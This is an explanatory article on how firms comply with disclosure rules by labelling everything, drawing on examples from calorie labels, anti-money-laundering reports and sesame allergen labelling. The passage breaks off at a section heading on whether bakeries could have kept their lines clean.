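# Compliance by universal disclosure in AI transparency rules

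## What a disclosure rule is for and how a disclosure becomes universal

A disclosure rule is a law that requires firms to state certain facts about what they sell. Food makers must list allergens, large restaurant chains in several countries must print calories on their menus, and tobacco companies must put health warnings on cigarette packs. More recently, legislators have written similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some require labels on AI-generated material, and others require developers to publish descriptions of their AI systems.

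Compliance by universal disclosure obeys a disclosure rule but defeats its purpose. Firms make the required statement about all or nearly all products, so buyers can no longer use it to tell which products have the property the rule covers, such as an ingredient, a hazard or the use of AI.

### Sorting products and changing them

*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure rules, describes the usual setting as one where a seller knows more about the product than the buyer does and the two have different interests. A disclosure rule lets each buyer act on the facts according to their own preferences, which is its main advantage over a ban. For example, someone trying to lose weight can use the calorie count on a menu, and everyone else can ignore it.

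For this to work, the disclosure has to distinguish some products from others. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, describe an ideal case in which a regulator measures the risk of every product, picks a cutoff, r*, and requires a warning on everything above it. People with some experience of the system then know that any product with a warning carries a risk of at least r*, and can weigh that against what the product is worth to them. Even in this case, if risks above the cutoff vary a great deal, a buyer cannot tell a product just over the cutoff from one many times as dangerous. Robinson and colleagues liken such a system to an alarm that sounds the same for a wolf and a puppy.

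A disclosure can also do good when hardly anyone reads it. For example, a firm may change a recipe to avoid having to print an embarrassing number. The upstream effect is a change in what firms make or do because they would otherwise have to disclose.

England's calorie rule makes it possible to examine the two mechanisms separately. Since April 2022, food businesses with 250 or more employees have had to show calories at the point of choice. Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, used the purchase records of a panel of about 7,500 people and found no evidence that the rule changed the calories people bought. Their estimate is imprecise, with an interval running from 471 fewer calories a week to 280 more, against an average of roughly 2,350. But Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating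 the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling*, reached a similar result by surveying 6,578 customers as they left restaurants. After the rule took effect, customers underestimated the calories in their meals by less than before, but bought about as many. Kalbus and Rinaldi (2025), in *Calorie labelling regulations in England*, cite a survey from late 2022 in which only 26% of customers noticed the labels and 14% used them.

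The menus did change a little. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the menus of 78 chains in September 2021 and September 2022 and found that the average item had fallen by 9 calories, or 2%. Chains had removed items averaging 458 calories and added new ones averaging 434, while the calories in items that stayed on the menu did not change. The study had no comparison group of chains outside the rule, so some of the decrease may have had other causes.

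### Four routes to a universal disclosure

Firms can make a disclosure universal in four ways:

- Adding the property. Firms put the property into products that lacked it and then disclose it truthfully, as some American bakers did with sesame.
- Over-warning. Firms warn whether or not the property is present, usually for fear of lawsuits, as many have under Proposition 65, a Californian law on toxic chemicals.
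- Asking everyone. Firms put the same request for consent to every person on every occasion, as websites do with cookie banners.
- Generic text. Firms publish a statement so broad that it would be equally true of most competitors.

Adding the property changes the product. Over-warning, blanket requests and generic text change only the words around it.

In the standard economic account that Loewenstein and colleagues review, a sceptical buyer treats silence as bad news, because a seller with good news would have shared it. Real buyers are poor at making this inference. Film studios withhold some films from critics when they expect bad reviews, and those films at first do better than films that critics saw and panned. Still, buyers can make the inference as long as some sellers stay silent. Once every product carries the same statement, they no longer can.

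A disclosure rule is meant to stop firms from lying by denying a property that their product has. A firm that discloses universally makes the opposite error and warns of a property that its product may not have. This is not quite lying, because the firm can often choose wording that is not strictly false, such as saying that the product "may contain" something.

Universal disclosure most resembles burying a fact in small print. In a 1999 product liability case quoted by the legal blogger Bexis, an American appeals court complained of labels "too prolix to read and too technical to understand". A patient reader, a consumer group or a piece of software can still find a fact buried in such a label, but a universal disclosure contains no fact about the particular product to find.

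The problem with universal disclosure is narrower than the one raised in the best-known attack on disclosure rules. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that such rules fail in general, mostly because people cannot use the information they receive. A reviewer in The Regulatory Review replied that they ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. Universal disclosure would be a problem even if every buyer read every label carefully.

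### A worked example

Suppose a market has 1,000 products and 100 of them have the property. Firms label carefully but make some mistakes, so they label 90 of the 100 products that have the property and 45 of the 900 that lack it. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a label appears on products with the property than on products without it. Here it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Before a buyer checks for a label, the odds that a product has the property are 1 to 9. Seeing a label multiplies those odds by 18, which gives 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

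Now suppose firms begin to over-warn, and labels appear on 99 of the 100 products with the property and 810 of the 900 without it. The likelihood ratio falls to 99% divided by 90%, or 1.1. A labelled product now has an 11% chance of having the property, compared with the 10% a buyer would have guessed without labels. A regulator who counted only omissions (missing labels on products that have the property) would record an improvement, because omissions fell from ten to one.

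The absence of a label is still informative. Only 1 of the 91 unlabeled products has the property, or about 1%, much as before. Someone with a strong reason to avoid the property can therefore still shop fairly safely, but from 91 products instead of 865. However, the useful signal is now a missing label, and people pay less attention to missing information than to information in front of them, according to the research that Loewenstein and colleagues review.

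Firms in the original market could instead add the property to 800 of the 900 products that lacked it and label everything truthfully. All 900 labels would be correct, and no product with the property would be unlabelled. But a buyer who wants to avoid the property would have only 100 suitable products, down from 900.

| | Careful labelling | Over-warning | Property added to 800 products |
|---|---|---|---|
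| Products with the property | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Products without it | 900 | 900 | 100 |
| Labels on products with the property | 90 | 99 | 900 |
| Labels on products without it | 45 | 810 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | 1.1 | infinite |
| Chance that a labelled product has the property | 67% | 11% | 100% |
| Chance that an unlabelled product has it | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Unlabelled products | 865 | 91 | 100 |

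A shopper would see almost the same number of labels whether firms over-warn (909) or add the property to their products (900). Over-warning hides information that accurate labels would restore, because the 810 wrongly labelled products are still on sale. When firms add the property, buyers lose the choice itself, and better labelling cannot bring it back. The likelihood ratio measures only the loss of information, so an audit of label accuracy would miss the loss of choice entirely. If firms added the property to the last 100 products as well, the ratio could not be calculated, because no product without the property would remain.

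Robinson and colleagues offer a way to put a value on lost information. They divide people according to whether the product is worth its risk to them and whether they give it up after a warning. The total payoff of the warning is

T = B<sub>N</sub>m<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>N</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + B<sub>P</sub>m<sub>3</sub> + W<sub>P</sub>m<sub>4</sub>

where each m is a number of people. Only B<sub>N</sub>m<sub>1</sub> is positive: it counts the people who ought to stop and do. The two W terms are the worry that the warning causes to those who carry on regardless, and B<sub>P</sub>m<sub>3</sub> is the loss to people who give up something that was good for them. Over-warning does harm whichever way buyers react. If they learn to ignore the label, m<sub>1</sub> shrinks, and if they keep obeying it, m<sub>3</sub> grows.

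The sums can be large even when the warning is sound. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised women of childbearing age to avoid a few kinds of high-mercury fish. Robinson and colleagues report a study by Shimshack and Ward, which found that the households at risk cut back on all seafood, at a health cost of about $30 per household. They would have gained about $587 if they had switched to low-mercury fish.

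### The warning on every cigarette pack

The warning on cigarette packs is a hard case for this definition. American law has required it on every pack since 1966, so it cannot help anyone choose between packs. By the arithmetic above, the warning looks worthless, which seems wrong.

The arithmetic is wrong because it uses the wrong comparison. The warning helps a smoker compare smoking with not smoking. Even when it appears on every pack, it still distinguishes cigarettes from goods in the shop that lack the property, such as bread. "Universal" therefore has to mean universal among the options the reader is choosing between. The warning is also true of every pack, so this is not a case of over-warning.

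There is reasonable evidence that these warnings teach people something. Trofor, Papadakis and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge of the health risks of smoking*, surveyed smokers in six European countries and found that their knowledge of particular diseases broadly matched the diseases named on the packs. That is only a correlation, but an experiment in four Asian countries supports the same conclusion. *Influence of Health Warnings on Beliefs about the Health Effects* (2017) found that pictures of a specific disease can strengthen people's belief that smoking causes it, especially for less familiar diseases.

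A universal warning can teach only a limited amount, since every pack carries the same few facts. *Changes in knowledge of the major harms of tobacco smoking* (Chung-Hall, Fong and colleagues, 2026) drew on surveys of smokers in 46 countries over two decades. Averaged over five harms, knowledge rose by only 0.14 percentage points a year. In the larger set of trend data, 92% of smokers already knew that smoking causes lung cancer, and that share was falling slightly, while 75% knew that it causes stroke, and that share was rising by 1.6 points a year. The study did not test the effect of pack warnings, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if warnings add most to knowledge of the less familiar harms.

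### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting disclosure rules to fail in this way rests on four premises:

1. The law punishes omission more than excess.
2. A blanket statement is cheap, and regulators and courts accept it.
3. Readers cannot tell a blanket statement from a considered one.
4. The value of the disclosure lay in telling products apart.

If the first three premises hold, a firm has good reason to disclose everything. The fourth makes universal disclosure a loss to the public, and it is the one that fails for cigarettes.

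*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents a formal model with very similar elements. A bank must report suspicious transfers to the government, but sees only an imperfect signal of whether a transfer is money laundering. It can choose whether to file a report but cannot convey how strong its suspicion is, and nobody can reconstruct the signal afterwards. The government fines the bank for failing to report laundering but never for reporting an innocent customer. As the fine rises, the bank reports transfers that look less and less suspicious. In the extreme case it reports all of them, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none.

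Takáts argues that product warnings work in much the same way, because an injured customer can sue over a missing warning, while an unnecessary one has no such obvious victim. In the Los Angeles Times column *Warning* (2016), W. Kip Viscusi, who co-wrote the wolf-or-puppy comparison, blamed the same legal caution for over-warning by American companies. The columnist gave the example of Nytol, a sleeping pill whose label warns that it may cause drowsiness.

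The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts found that in the United States, fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. This is consistent with the model but does not prove it. By contrast, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressure to disclose does not always produce many empty statements, so the premises need checking for each rule.

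The main objection to the argument is that disclosure may still change what producers do even if readers learn nothing from it. Since 2006 American food labels have had to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Most shoppers had little idea what counted as a high level, but the FDA estimates that consumption fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012. Robinson and colleagues judge that reformulation by manufacturers was substantial, although local bans, lawsuits and bad publicity also played a part. In the European Union, manufacturers improved their appliances until so many reached the top energy grade, A, that the label no longer distinguished between them and regulators had to create A+ and A++.

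In both cases, however, firms gained by changing the product. A manufacturer that got below 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving could list the amount as zero and advertise that on the front of the packet. Over-warning removes that reward, because a firm that removes a hazard ends up with the same label as a firm that leaves it in. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023), a review, gives this some support. Nearly all the studies of labels that rate the food, such as traffic-light colours, found that manufacturers had reformulated their products, while the only two studies of labels that give figures without a rating found no effect.

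A disclosure rule could still influence firms after its sorting effect ends if managers overestimate how closely the public reads disclosures. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect this is partly why firms improve products in response to labels their customers ignore. They also question whether the effect will last once sellers realise how few people read the labels.

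## Why a firm would rather disclose everything

Suppose a manufacturer thinks there is a 5% chance that its product has a property the law requires it to disclose. If the firm says nothing and the product has the property, it will pay $100,000 in penalties, so the expected penalty for saying nothing is $5,000. A test that gives a certain answer costs $3,000. A label puts off some buyers and costs $500 in lost sales. The label is the cheapest option in this hypothetical example, which is how lopsided penalties and cheap blanket statements together lead to universal disclosure.

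### Four options and what they cost

The firm can do one of four things:

- Stay silent. A 5% chance of a $100,000 penalty has an expected cost of $5,000.
- Test and label accurately. The firm pays $3,000 for the test and has a 5% chance of losing $500 in sales, which comes to $3,025.
- Label without testing. The firm loses $500 in sales and pays nothing else.
- Add the property and label. If adding it costs $200, the total is $700.

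The blanket label is the cheapest option, at about a sixth of the cost of testing. If every firm faces the same costs, every product will carry the label, even though 95% of products lack the property.

Suppose the law also punishes false labels, at an expected cost of $3,000 each. A blanket label has a 95% chance of being false, so the penalty adds $2,850 and brings its expected cost to $3,350. Testing is then cheaper than a blanket label. But a firm that can add the property for $200 still pays only $700, because its label is true and it avoids the penalty.

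| Option | Expected cost | No penalty for false labels | $3,000 penalty for a false label | No such penalty, but a label costs $50,000 in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | pF | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Test and label accurately | t + ps | $3,025 | $3,025 | $5,500 |
| Label without testing | s + (1 − p)g | $500 | $3,350 | $50,000 |
| Add the property and label | a + s | $700 | $700 | $50,200 |

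Here p is the chance that the property is present, F is the penalty for omission, t is the cost of a test, s is the sales lost to a label, g is the expected penalty for a false label, and a is the cost of adding the property.

A firm prefers a blanket label to silence when p is greater than s/F, a threshold of 0.5% in the original example. Doubling F, the penalty for omission, halves that threshold. However, F adds only to the cost of silence, so raising it can push a silent firm to act but gives a firm that already uses a blanket label no reason to test instead.

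A test saves the firm money only if it shows that the product lacks the property, because the firm can then leave the label off and save s + g. Testing is therefore cheaper than a blanket label if t, the price of the test, is less than (1 − p)(s + g). With no penalty for false labels, the expected saving is $475, far below the test's $3,000 price. The expected penalty for a false label would have to exceed about $2,660 for testing to be cheaper.

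Adding the property becomes attractive at a much lower penalty. It is cheaper than a blanket label when its cost, a, is less than (1 − p)g, so a firm that can add the property for $200 will switch once the expected penalty for a false label passes about $211. Adding the property is also cheaper than testing if it costs less than $2,525. A regulator who punishes false labels may therefore only lead firms to add ingredients instead of over-warning. American bakers who feared recalls faced a similar choice with sesame.

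If a label costs enough in sales, the firm switches from labelling everything to labelling nothing. With no penalty for false labels, it labels without testing until a label costs more than about $3,158 in sales, and above that it tests first. Above $40,000, testing isn't worthwhile even if there is only a 5% chance that the product needs a label, so the firm stays silent and risks the penalty for omitting a required one. Over-warning should therefore be most common where a label barely affects sales, and concealment where a label would sharply reduce them.

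The sales a firm loses by labelling its product also depend on what competitors do. Buyers who want to avoid a label need an unlabelled product to switch to. As more firms label, fewer such products remain, so each firm loses less by labelling. If the loss fell from $500 to $50, a firm would prefer a blanket label to silence at any chance above 0.05%. Over-warning can therefore spread to firms whose products carry very little risk.

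### Takáts's model of the reporting bank

In Takáts's model of money-laundering reports, the bank has two jobs, monitoring and reporting, and the government has only one fine to influence both. The bank first decides whether to pay to monitor a transaction. It must monitor to see the signal, which is either high or low, and to file a report, which also costs money. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it can fine the bank only if its own investigation uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

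Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not from Takáts, that 5% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 14% of transactions, and 32% of those are laundering, compared with only 0.6% of the rest. A bank that reports only the transactions with high signals gives the government a useful list of suspects. If it reports everything, each reported transaction has a 5% chance of being laundering, which the government already knew.

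Suppose also that monitoring a transaction costs the bank $300 and filing a report costs $100. The bank's choice depends on the expected fine for unreported laundering, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government discovers the laundering without a report. If the expected fine is below about $7,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. If it is above $17,200, the bank reports even low-signal transactions, because a 0.6% chance of the fine then outweighs the cost of filing. The bank monitors its customers and reports selectively only when the expected fine is between these two levels.

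If monitoring cost more than $760, there would be no such middle range, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. A higher filing cost would reopen the range, which is why Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report.

As the fine rises, prosecutions first increase and then, once the bank reports everything, fall back to the level they would have with no reports. Takáts calls this the "information Laffer curve", after the idea that raising a tax rate too far reduces revenue. An excessive fine is worse than none because the government learns nothing in either case, but under the excessive fine the bank also pays for monitoring and paperwork.

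More surprisingly, the best fine is lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder on its own and is already more likely to discover the bank's omissions.

In one respect, the problem is worse for product labels than in Takáts's model. Takáts assumes that a bank must monitor a transaction before reporting it, because the form requires details, so a bank that reports everything at least knows which transactions looked suspicious. A manufacturer can print a label without testing anything, so one that labels everything may know no more about its product than its customers do.

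### Defensive reporting by banks

Regulators call this behaviour "defensive filing". William Fox, a former director of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US agency that receives the reports and imposes the fines, defined it as reporting activity that "really is not suspicious". BankersOnline quotes Fox as saying that everyone knew it was happening. In the news brief *Fox tackles SAR proliferation* (SAR stands for "suspicious activity report"), Fox conceded that banks' reluctance to risk not filing was justified.

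Takáts cites American figures in support of the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Takáts calculates that the annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of 20,381 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by 44,531 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions had already peaked in 1999. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* puts the increase in reports after the Patriot Act, an American counter-terrorism law of 2001, at 55% over the earlier trend. But the attacks of September 2001 also made banks and investigators more alert, so the fines cannot explain the whole increase.

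The Law Commission's *Anti-money laundering* (2019), a British review, examined a sample of suspicious activity reports. According to a law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *UK money laundering and the future of SARs* (2019), 15% of them did not meet the legal standard of suspicion, which would imply 4,121 unnecessary reports between October 2015 and March 2017. According to another law firm's summary, Ropes & Gray's *Anti Money Laundering Law Commission Proposes Reforms to the SARs Regime* (2019), only 52.4% properly set out reasonable grounds for suspicion, though British law did not require this.

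These figures show a good deal of poor reporting, but most of the sampled reports met the legal standard, which is far from the extreme case in which a bank reports everything. British banks also have a strong reason to over-report, because a report can shield the bank from criminal liability (Saugman and Firth, 2019, *Wire Debates Law Commission Proposals on Suspicious Activity Reporting*).

A rise in the number of reports is weak evidence of defensive filing by itself, because it can have other causes. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dirty Money*, argue that American banks under pressure to make profits adopt lax reporting policies, which attract criminal customers and so lead to more suspicious activity. They find more reports in counties where banks face more competition and earn lower profits. If so, a rise in reports can reflect a rise in crime. Thomson Reuters' *Suspicious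 Activity Reports 2023* (2023) lists defensive filing as one possible cause of the surge in American reports between 2020 and 2022, alongside regulatory pressure, better detection, pandemic relief programmes and the spread of mobile banking.

Banks may also over-report because not filing a report creates paperwork too. In *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, Hurley (2025), the US Treasury official responsible for the system, said banks faced growing expectations to document each decision not to file. In Takáts's model, this would reduce what a bank saves by not filing. If documenting the decision cost as much as filing, even a tiny fine would make the bank report everything. In guidance published in October 2025, the NCUA (2025), the American regulator of credit unions, said the law does not require such documentation.

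### Why firms with good news may stay quiet

Firms whose products lack the property have an obvious reason to resist over-warning, since they could advertise the fact. Two papers from 1981 set out why this should lead buyers to treat any remaining silence as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If every number is equally likely, the argument runs as follows:

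1. When all sellers are silent, buyers pay for the average box, which holds 50 apples.
2. Sellers with more than 50 apples do better by announcing the number.
3. Buyers now expect a silent seller's box to hold 25 apples on average, so sellers with more than 25 announce their number too.
4. This continues until buyers assume that a silent seller's box is empty.

Grossman applies the same reasoning to vague statements. A seller who promises at least six apples must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers should assume the worst that the wording allows, so the seller may as well tell the whole truth. This holds even for a monopolist. By the same logic, a shopper should read "may contain sesame" as "contains sesame", because a firm that knew its product had no sesame would say so.

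*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot falsify them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will make a different report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product. But a rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so if some products were overrated, others would have to be underrated. A salesman with an underrated product would reveal everything instead, so the buyer must end up rating every product accurately.

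If these papers' assumptions held, a disclosure rule would add nothing to a ban on lying. Over-warning could not last, because a firm whose product lacked the property would say so and charge more.

The result assumes, among other things, that sellers know their own products. Suppose 50 of 1,000 products have the property, but only 200 firms, a representative fifth, have tested. Of these, 190 find nothing and advertise the result, while the other 10 keep quiet. The 800 untested firms have nothing to announce. Of the 810 silent firms' products, 50, or 6.2%, have the property, so buyers should treat silence as barely worse than the 5% average. If every firm had tested, silence would mean that the product certainly had the property. Milgrom acknowledges that the result requires buyers to be able to detect when a seller is concealing something. Here they cannot, because they have no way to tell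 whether a silent seller has tested.

The papers also assume that disclosures are easy to verify, as when someone counts apples or weighs a diamond. Grossman sets aside facts that are hard to convey, such as a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need years of medical training to appreciate.

Absence can be just as hard to prove, since a test may miss a trace or check only a sample. Suppose the manufacturer's $3,000 test misses the property one time in ten when it is present. The firm still has a 0.5% risk of an omission, with an expected cost of $500, and the total cost of testing rises to about $3,520. The blanket label is again cheaper, even with the $3,000 penalty for false labels.

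The four-option model shows when firms will reveal good news. If there is no penalty for false labels, a firm that tests its product and finds it lacks the property keeps the $500 in sales that a label would have cost. This happens 95% of the time, so the expected gain from testing is $475. Firms would test if testing were free, as in Grossman's example, but at $3,000 a test they are better off not knowing.

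Milgrom also describes an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman makes only uninformative ones. Milgrom rejects this outcome as unnatural because a real buyer would respond to precise information. But in a market full of blanket labels, precise information may be too expensive for any firm to provide. Buyers then have good reason to ignore the labels, and firms have little reason to improve them.

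### Honest uncertainty

A firm that isn't worried about lawsuits may also over-disclose, because it doesn't know what is in its product or what the law requires and believes that a warning is the responsible choice. According to Mayer Brown, the Law Commission blamed poor reports partly on confusion about the rules, as well as on fear of prosecution. Takáts notes that the rules in the United States deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot learn how to avoid a report.

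Readers see the same label whether a firm discloses everything out of confusion or fear. The motive matters to a regulator, though, because clearer rules would help a confused firm but might do little for a frightened one.

Changing only the penalty can distinguish an honestly uncertain firm from a defensive one. An honestly uncertain firm labels its product when it thinks the risk is high enough for buyers to want to know, and a larger penalty gives it no reason to change that decision. A defensive firm labels its product whenever the risk exceeds s/F, so a larger penalty leads it to label lower-risk products as well.

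The Italian inspections that Gara and colleagues studied come fairly close to this test. Reports increased most clearly when the authorities followed up with an intervention. The additional reports were not mainly low quality, as they would have been if banks were only being defensive, so some banks had probably been reporting too little before. But an inspection can teach a bank what to look for as well as frighten it, so the study cannot fully separate the two motives.

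Clearer guidance is another way to test whether a bank over-reports out of confusion or fear of punishment. If a regulator explains that a certain kind of case needs no report, a confused bank should stop reporting those cases, but a defensive bank will continue unless the regulator also promises not to punish it for leaving them out.

The most direct evidence would be reports about customers the bank knows to be innocent, since uncertainty cannot explain those. Hurley said that banks were "flooding the system" with reports of structuring (splitting up deposits to stay below a reporting limit) about businesses they knew to be legitimate. But Hurley gave no figures, and was arguing for lighter regulation to an audience of compliance staff.

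A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April 2026 could provide better evidence. According to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule would reserve significant enforcement for systemic or serious failures in how a bank runs its programme. This should lower the expected penalty for an isolated omission. If banks then filed fewer reports but just as many useful ones, that would suggest many of the earlier reports had been defensive. However, the rule would also encourage banks to move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones, so even a clear fall in reports would not show how much the lower penalty contributed.

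## Allergen labels: adding sesame in order to declare it

Since January 2023, American law has required manufacturers to declare sesame as an allergen on packaged food. Some bakeries responded by putting a little sesame into bread that had never contained it and listing it as an ingredient. Their labels were true, but people allergic to sesame, whom Congress had meant to help, could no longer eat the bread.

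### Why adding sesame was the cheap lawful option

The bakeries were responding to five rules, which American lawmakers and regulators built up over two decades:

1. Declare major allergens. The Food Allergen Labeling and Consumer Protection Act of 2004 requires packaged food to name any ingredient that comes from eight major allergens, such as milk, wheat and peanuts. Even a small amount in a spice mix counts.
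2. Declare sesame too. The FASTER Act, which Congress passed in 2021, made sesame the ninth major allergen from 1 January 2023.
3. Prevent cross-contact. Cross-contact is the accidental transfer of an allergen into food whose recipe does not include it, for example from seeds left on a conveyor belt. Manufacturers must prevent it or keep it to a minimum, and a warning on the label does not excuse them.
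4. No threshold for traces. The FDA's *Virtual Public Meeting and Listening Session on Food Allergen Thresholds* (2026), a meeting notice, states that the agency has not established or endorsed any threshold for an allergen.
5. No false ingredients. The FDA treats a label as false or misleading if it lists an allergen that is not in the recipe.

Suppose a bakery makes sesame buns and plain loaves on the same equipment. *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, by Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres, describes three ways a firm like this can reduce its risk of a recall: remove the allergen from everything, add it to everything, or keep making both kinds of food and prevent cross-contact. The bakery could also keep its recipes and change only the label.

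| Option | Is it lawful? | Can undeclared sesame still lead to a recall? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or separate the lines | Yes | Yes, if traces remain | Cleaning, testing, equipment |
| Stop using sesame | Yes | Very unlikely | Lost sales of sesame buns |
| Print "may contain sesame" | Yes, if true | Yes | Almost nothing |
| List sesame without adding it | No | No | Possible action by the FDA |
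| Add sesame and list it | Yes | No | A little sesame and some lost customers |

Only the last option is cheap, lawful and safe from a recall for undeclared sesame. The ban on listing ingredients that a product doesn't contain helps to explain why some bakeries added sesame to their bread as well as to the label, as the four-option cost model predicts.

Sesame suits this strategy unusually well. Bakeries find it hard to keep sesame seeds and flour out of other products. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues quote a representative of Commercial Food Sanitation who compared the task to asking bakers to "go to the beach and remove all the sand". A small amount of sesame flour also hardly changes the taste or look of bread. And the bakery loses few customers, because few people are allergic to sesame. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.23% of consumers, while the charity Food Allergy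 Research & Education (FARE) puts the number at 1.6 million Americans, or about 0.5%.

Firms had this incentive before the FASTER Act. In 2016, news outlets reported that Kellogg's planned to add small amounts of peanut flour to several kinds of cracker that had not contained peanut, and customers petitioned against it. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues mention only a few such cases under the 2004 act. One likely reason is that adding peanut offends far more customers than adding sesame.

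### The FDA's reply and the Bimbo case

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to stop manufacturers from adding allergens to avoid the cross-contact rules. The agency replied on 26 July that adding sesame and declaring it "is not violative", but it accepted part of the petition. According to *Statement of Robert Earl, Vice President, Regulatory Affairs, FARE* (Earl, 2023), the FDA agreed that a firm cannot deal with cross-contact simply by naming the allergen on the label.

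The FDA allowed bakeries to add sesame to every loaf, but not to declare sesame in bread that contained none. It still disliked the practice of adding sesame. In a 2023 statement quoted by Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, its commissioner, Robert Califf, said the practice had "an outcome we do not support" and that nobody had expected the law to reduce the number of safe products.

Bimbo Bakeries USA, which makes Sara Lee bread, soon tested the second half of that position. The FDA objected in a warning letter, *Bimbo Bakeries USA, Inc* (2024), to four kinds of Sara Lee bread that listed sesame seeds although the recipes had none. A loaf from Brownberry, another Bimbo brand, listed walnuts, almonds and hazelnuts that were not in its recipe.

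Bimbo's explanation combined two of the routes to universal disclosure, adding the allergen and over-warning. According to FARE's *Consumer groups concerned by Bimbo Bakeries response to FDA warning letter* (2024), the company had failed to control traces of sesame at some plants, so it added sesame to everything that shared a line with sesame products. Other plants made the same breads without sesame, but Bimbo listed sesame on every product with the same name to keep the packaging consistent.

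Shoppers cannot tell a loaf with added sesame flour from a sesame-free loaf with the same label, which creates a danger that neither practice would create alone. Someone with a sesame allergy might eat the sesame-free loaf, feel fine, and decide that the label is only a precaution. The next loaf, in an identical wrapper, could contain sesame flour.

Bimbo told the FDA in July 2024 that it would keep its sesame labels, which it considered "the most protective" approach for allergic customers. It did correct the tree-nut labels, according to ABC News' *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back*. If a firm ignores a warning letter, the FDA can respond with anything from a recall to criminal charges, but CSPI's Sarah Sorscher said it was unclear what the agency would do. If the agency did nothing, a firm like Bimbo would lose very little by breaking the ban on listing ingredients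 that a food doesn't contain, and listing sesame without adding it would become the cheapest option.

### What the ingredient lists show

Newspapers reported in 2022 and 2023 that bakers and restaurant chains, including Olive Garden and Chick-fil-A, were adding sesame to their food. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first systematic check of whether manufacturers in general had done the same.

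The researchers used a US Department of Agriculture database of branded and store-brand foods that account for about 85% of American food and drink sales. The database keeps successive versions of each product's ingredient list. They took every product that had listed sesame at any time between 2017 and October 2024 and looked for those where sesame had been added to or removed from the list.

More than 95% of these products had listed sesame in every version. Among the rest, the researchers counted 240 additions of sesame and 182 removals. Manufacturers made 59% of the additions and 50% of the removals in 2023, the year the federal rule took effect. A 2019 Illinois law that also required sesame labels had produced a much smaller response.

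Breads and buns made up 69% of the additions but only 30% of the removals. Multiplying the published percentages by the totals gives approximate numbers of products:

| Type of food | Sesame added | Sesame removed | Change in sesame-free products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breads and buns | 166 | 55 | −111 |
| Snacks | 19 | 31 | +12 |
| Frozen meals | 17 | 15 | −2 |
| Baking mixes | 2 | 18 | +16 |
| Everything else | 36 | 63 | +27 |
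| Total | 240 | 182 | −58 |

The popular story therefore holds for bread but not for food in general. Bakers added sesame about three times as often as they removed it. Across all other foods, removals outnumbered additions by about 127 to 74, so reformulation gave shoppers with sesame allergies slightly more choice among those foods. The same law prompted both the additions and the removals, and the removals are the kind of upstream effect that supporters of disclosure rules hope for.

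The 95% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers only products that had listed sesame at some point, most of which people with sesame allergies were already avoiding. The share of sesame-free breads to which manufacturers added sesame would be more useful, but the study does not provide it because the researchers left out products that never listed sesame. They also counted products rather than sales, so a supermarket's own-label sandwich loaf counts the same as a niche cracker, although many of the changes affected major brands or store brands with national distribution.

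The study also relies on what firms printed, so if Bimbo began listing sesame on a bread without adding any, the database would record an addition. Some of the 240 cases may be false labels on unchanged bread. The effect is the same for a shopper who trusts the label, but the FDA can act against a false label and says it cannot act against a true one.

Bakers had reason to fear sesame recalls. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues found 115 sesame recalls in FDA records from January 2012 to September 2024, and 46% of them, or about 53, came in 2023. Recalls affected 26 firms that year and another 14 in the first nine months of 2024. Breads and similar baked goods made up about a third of the total. The 2023 peak is not evidence that food became more dangerous, because recalls were bound to rise once sesame became a major allergen, even if factories were no dirtier than before.

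### Could the bakeries have kept their lines clean?

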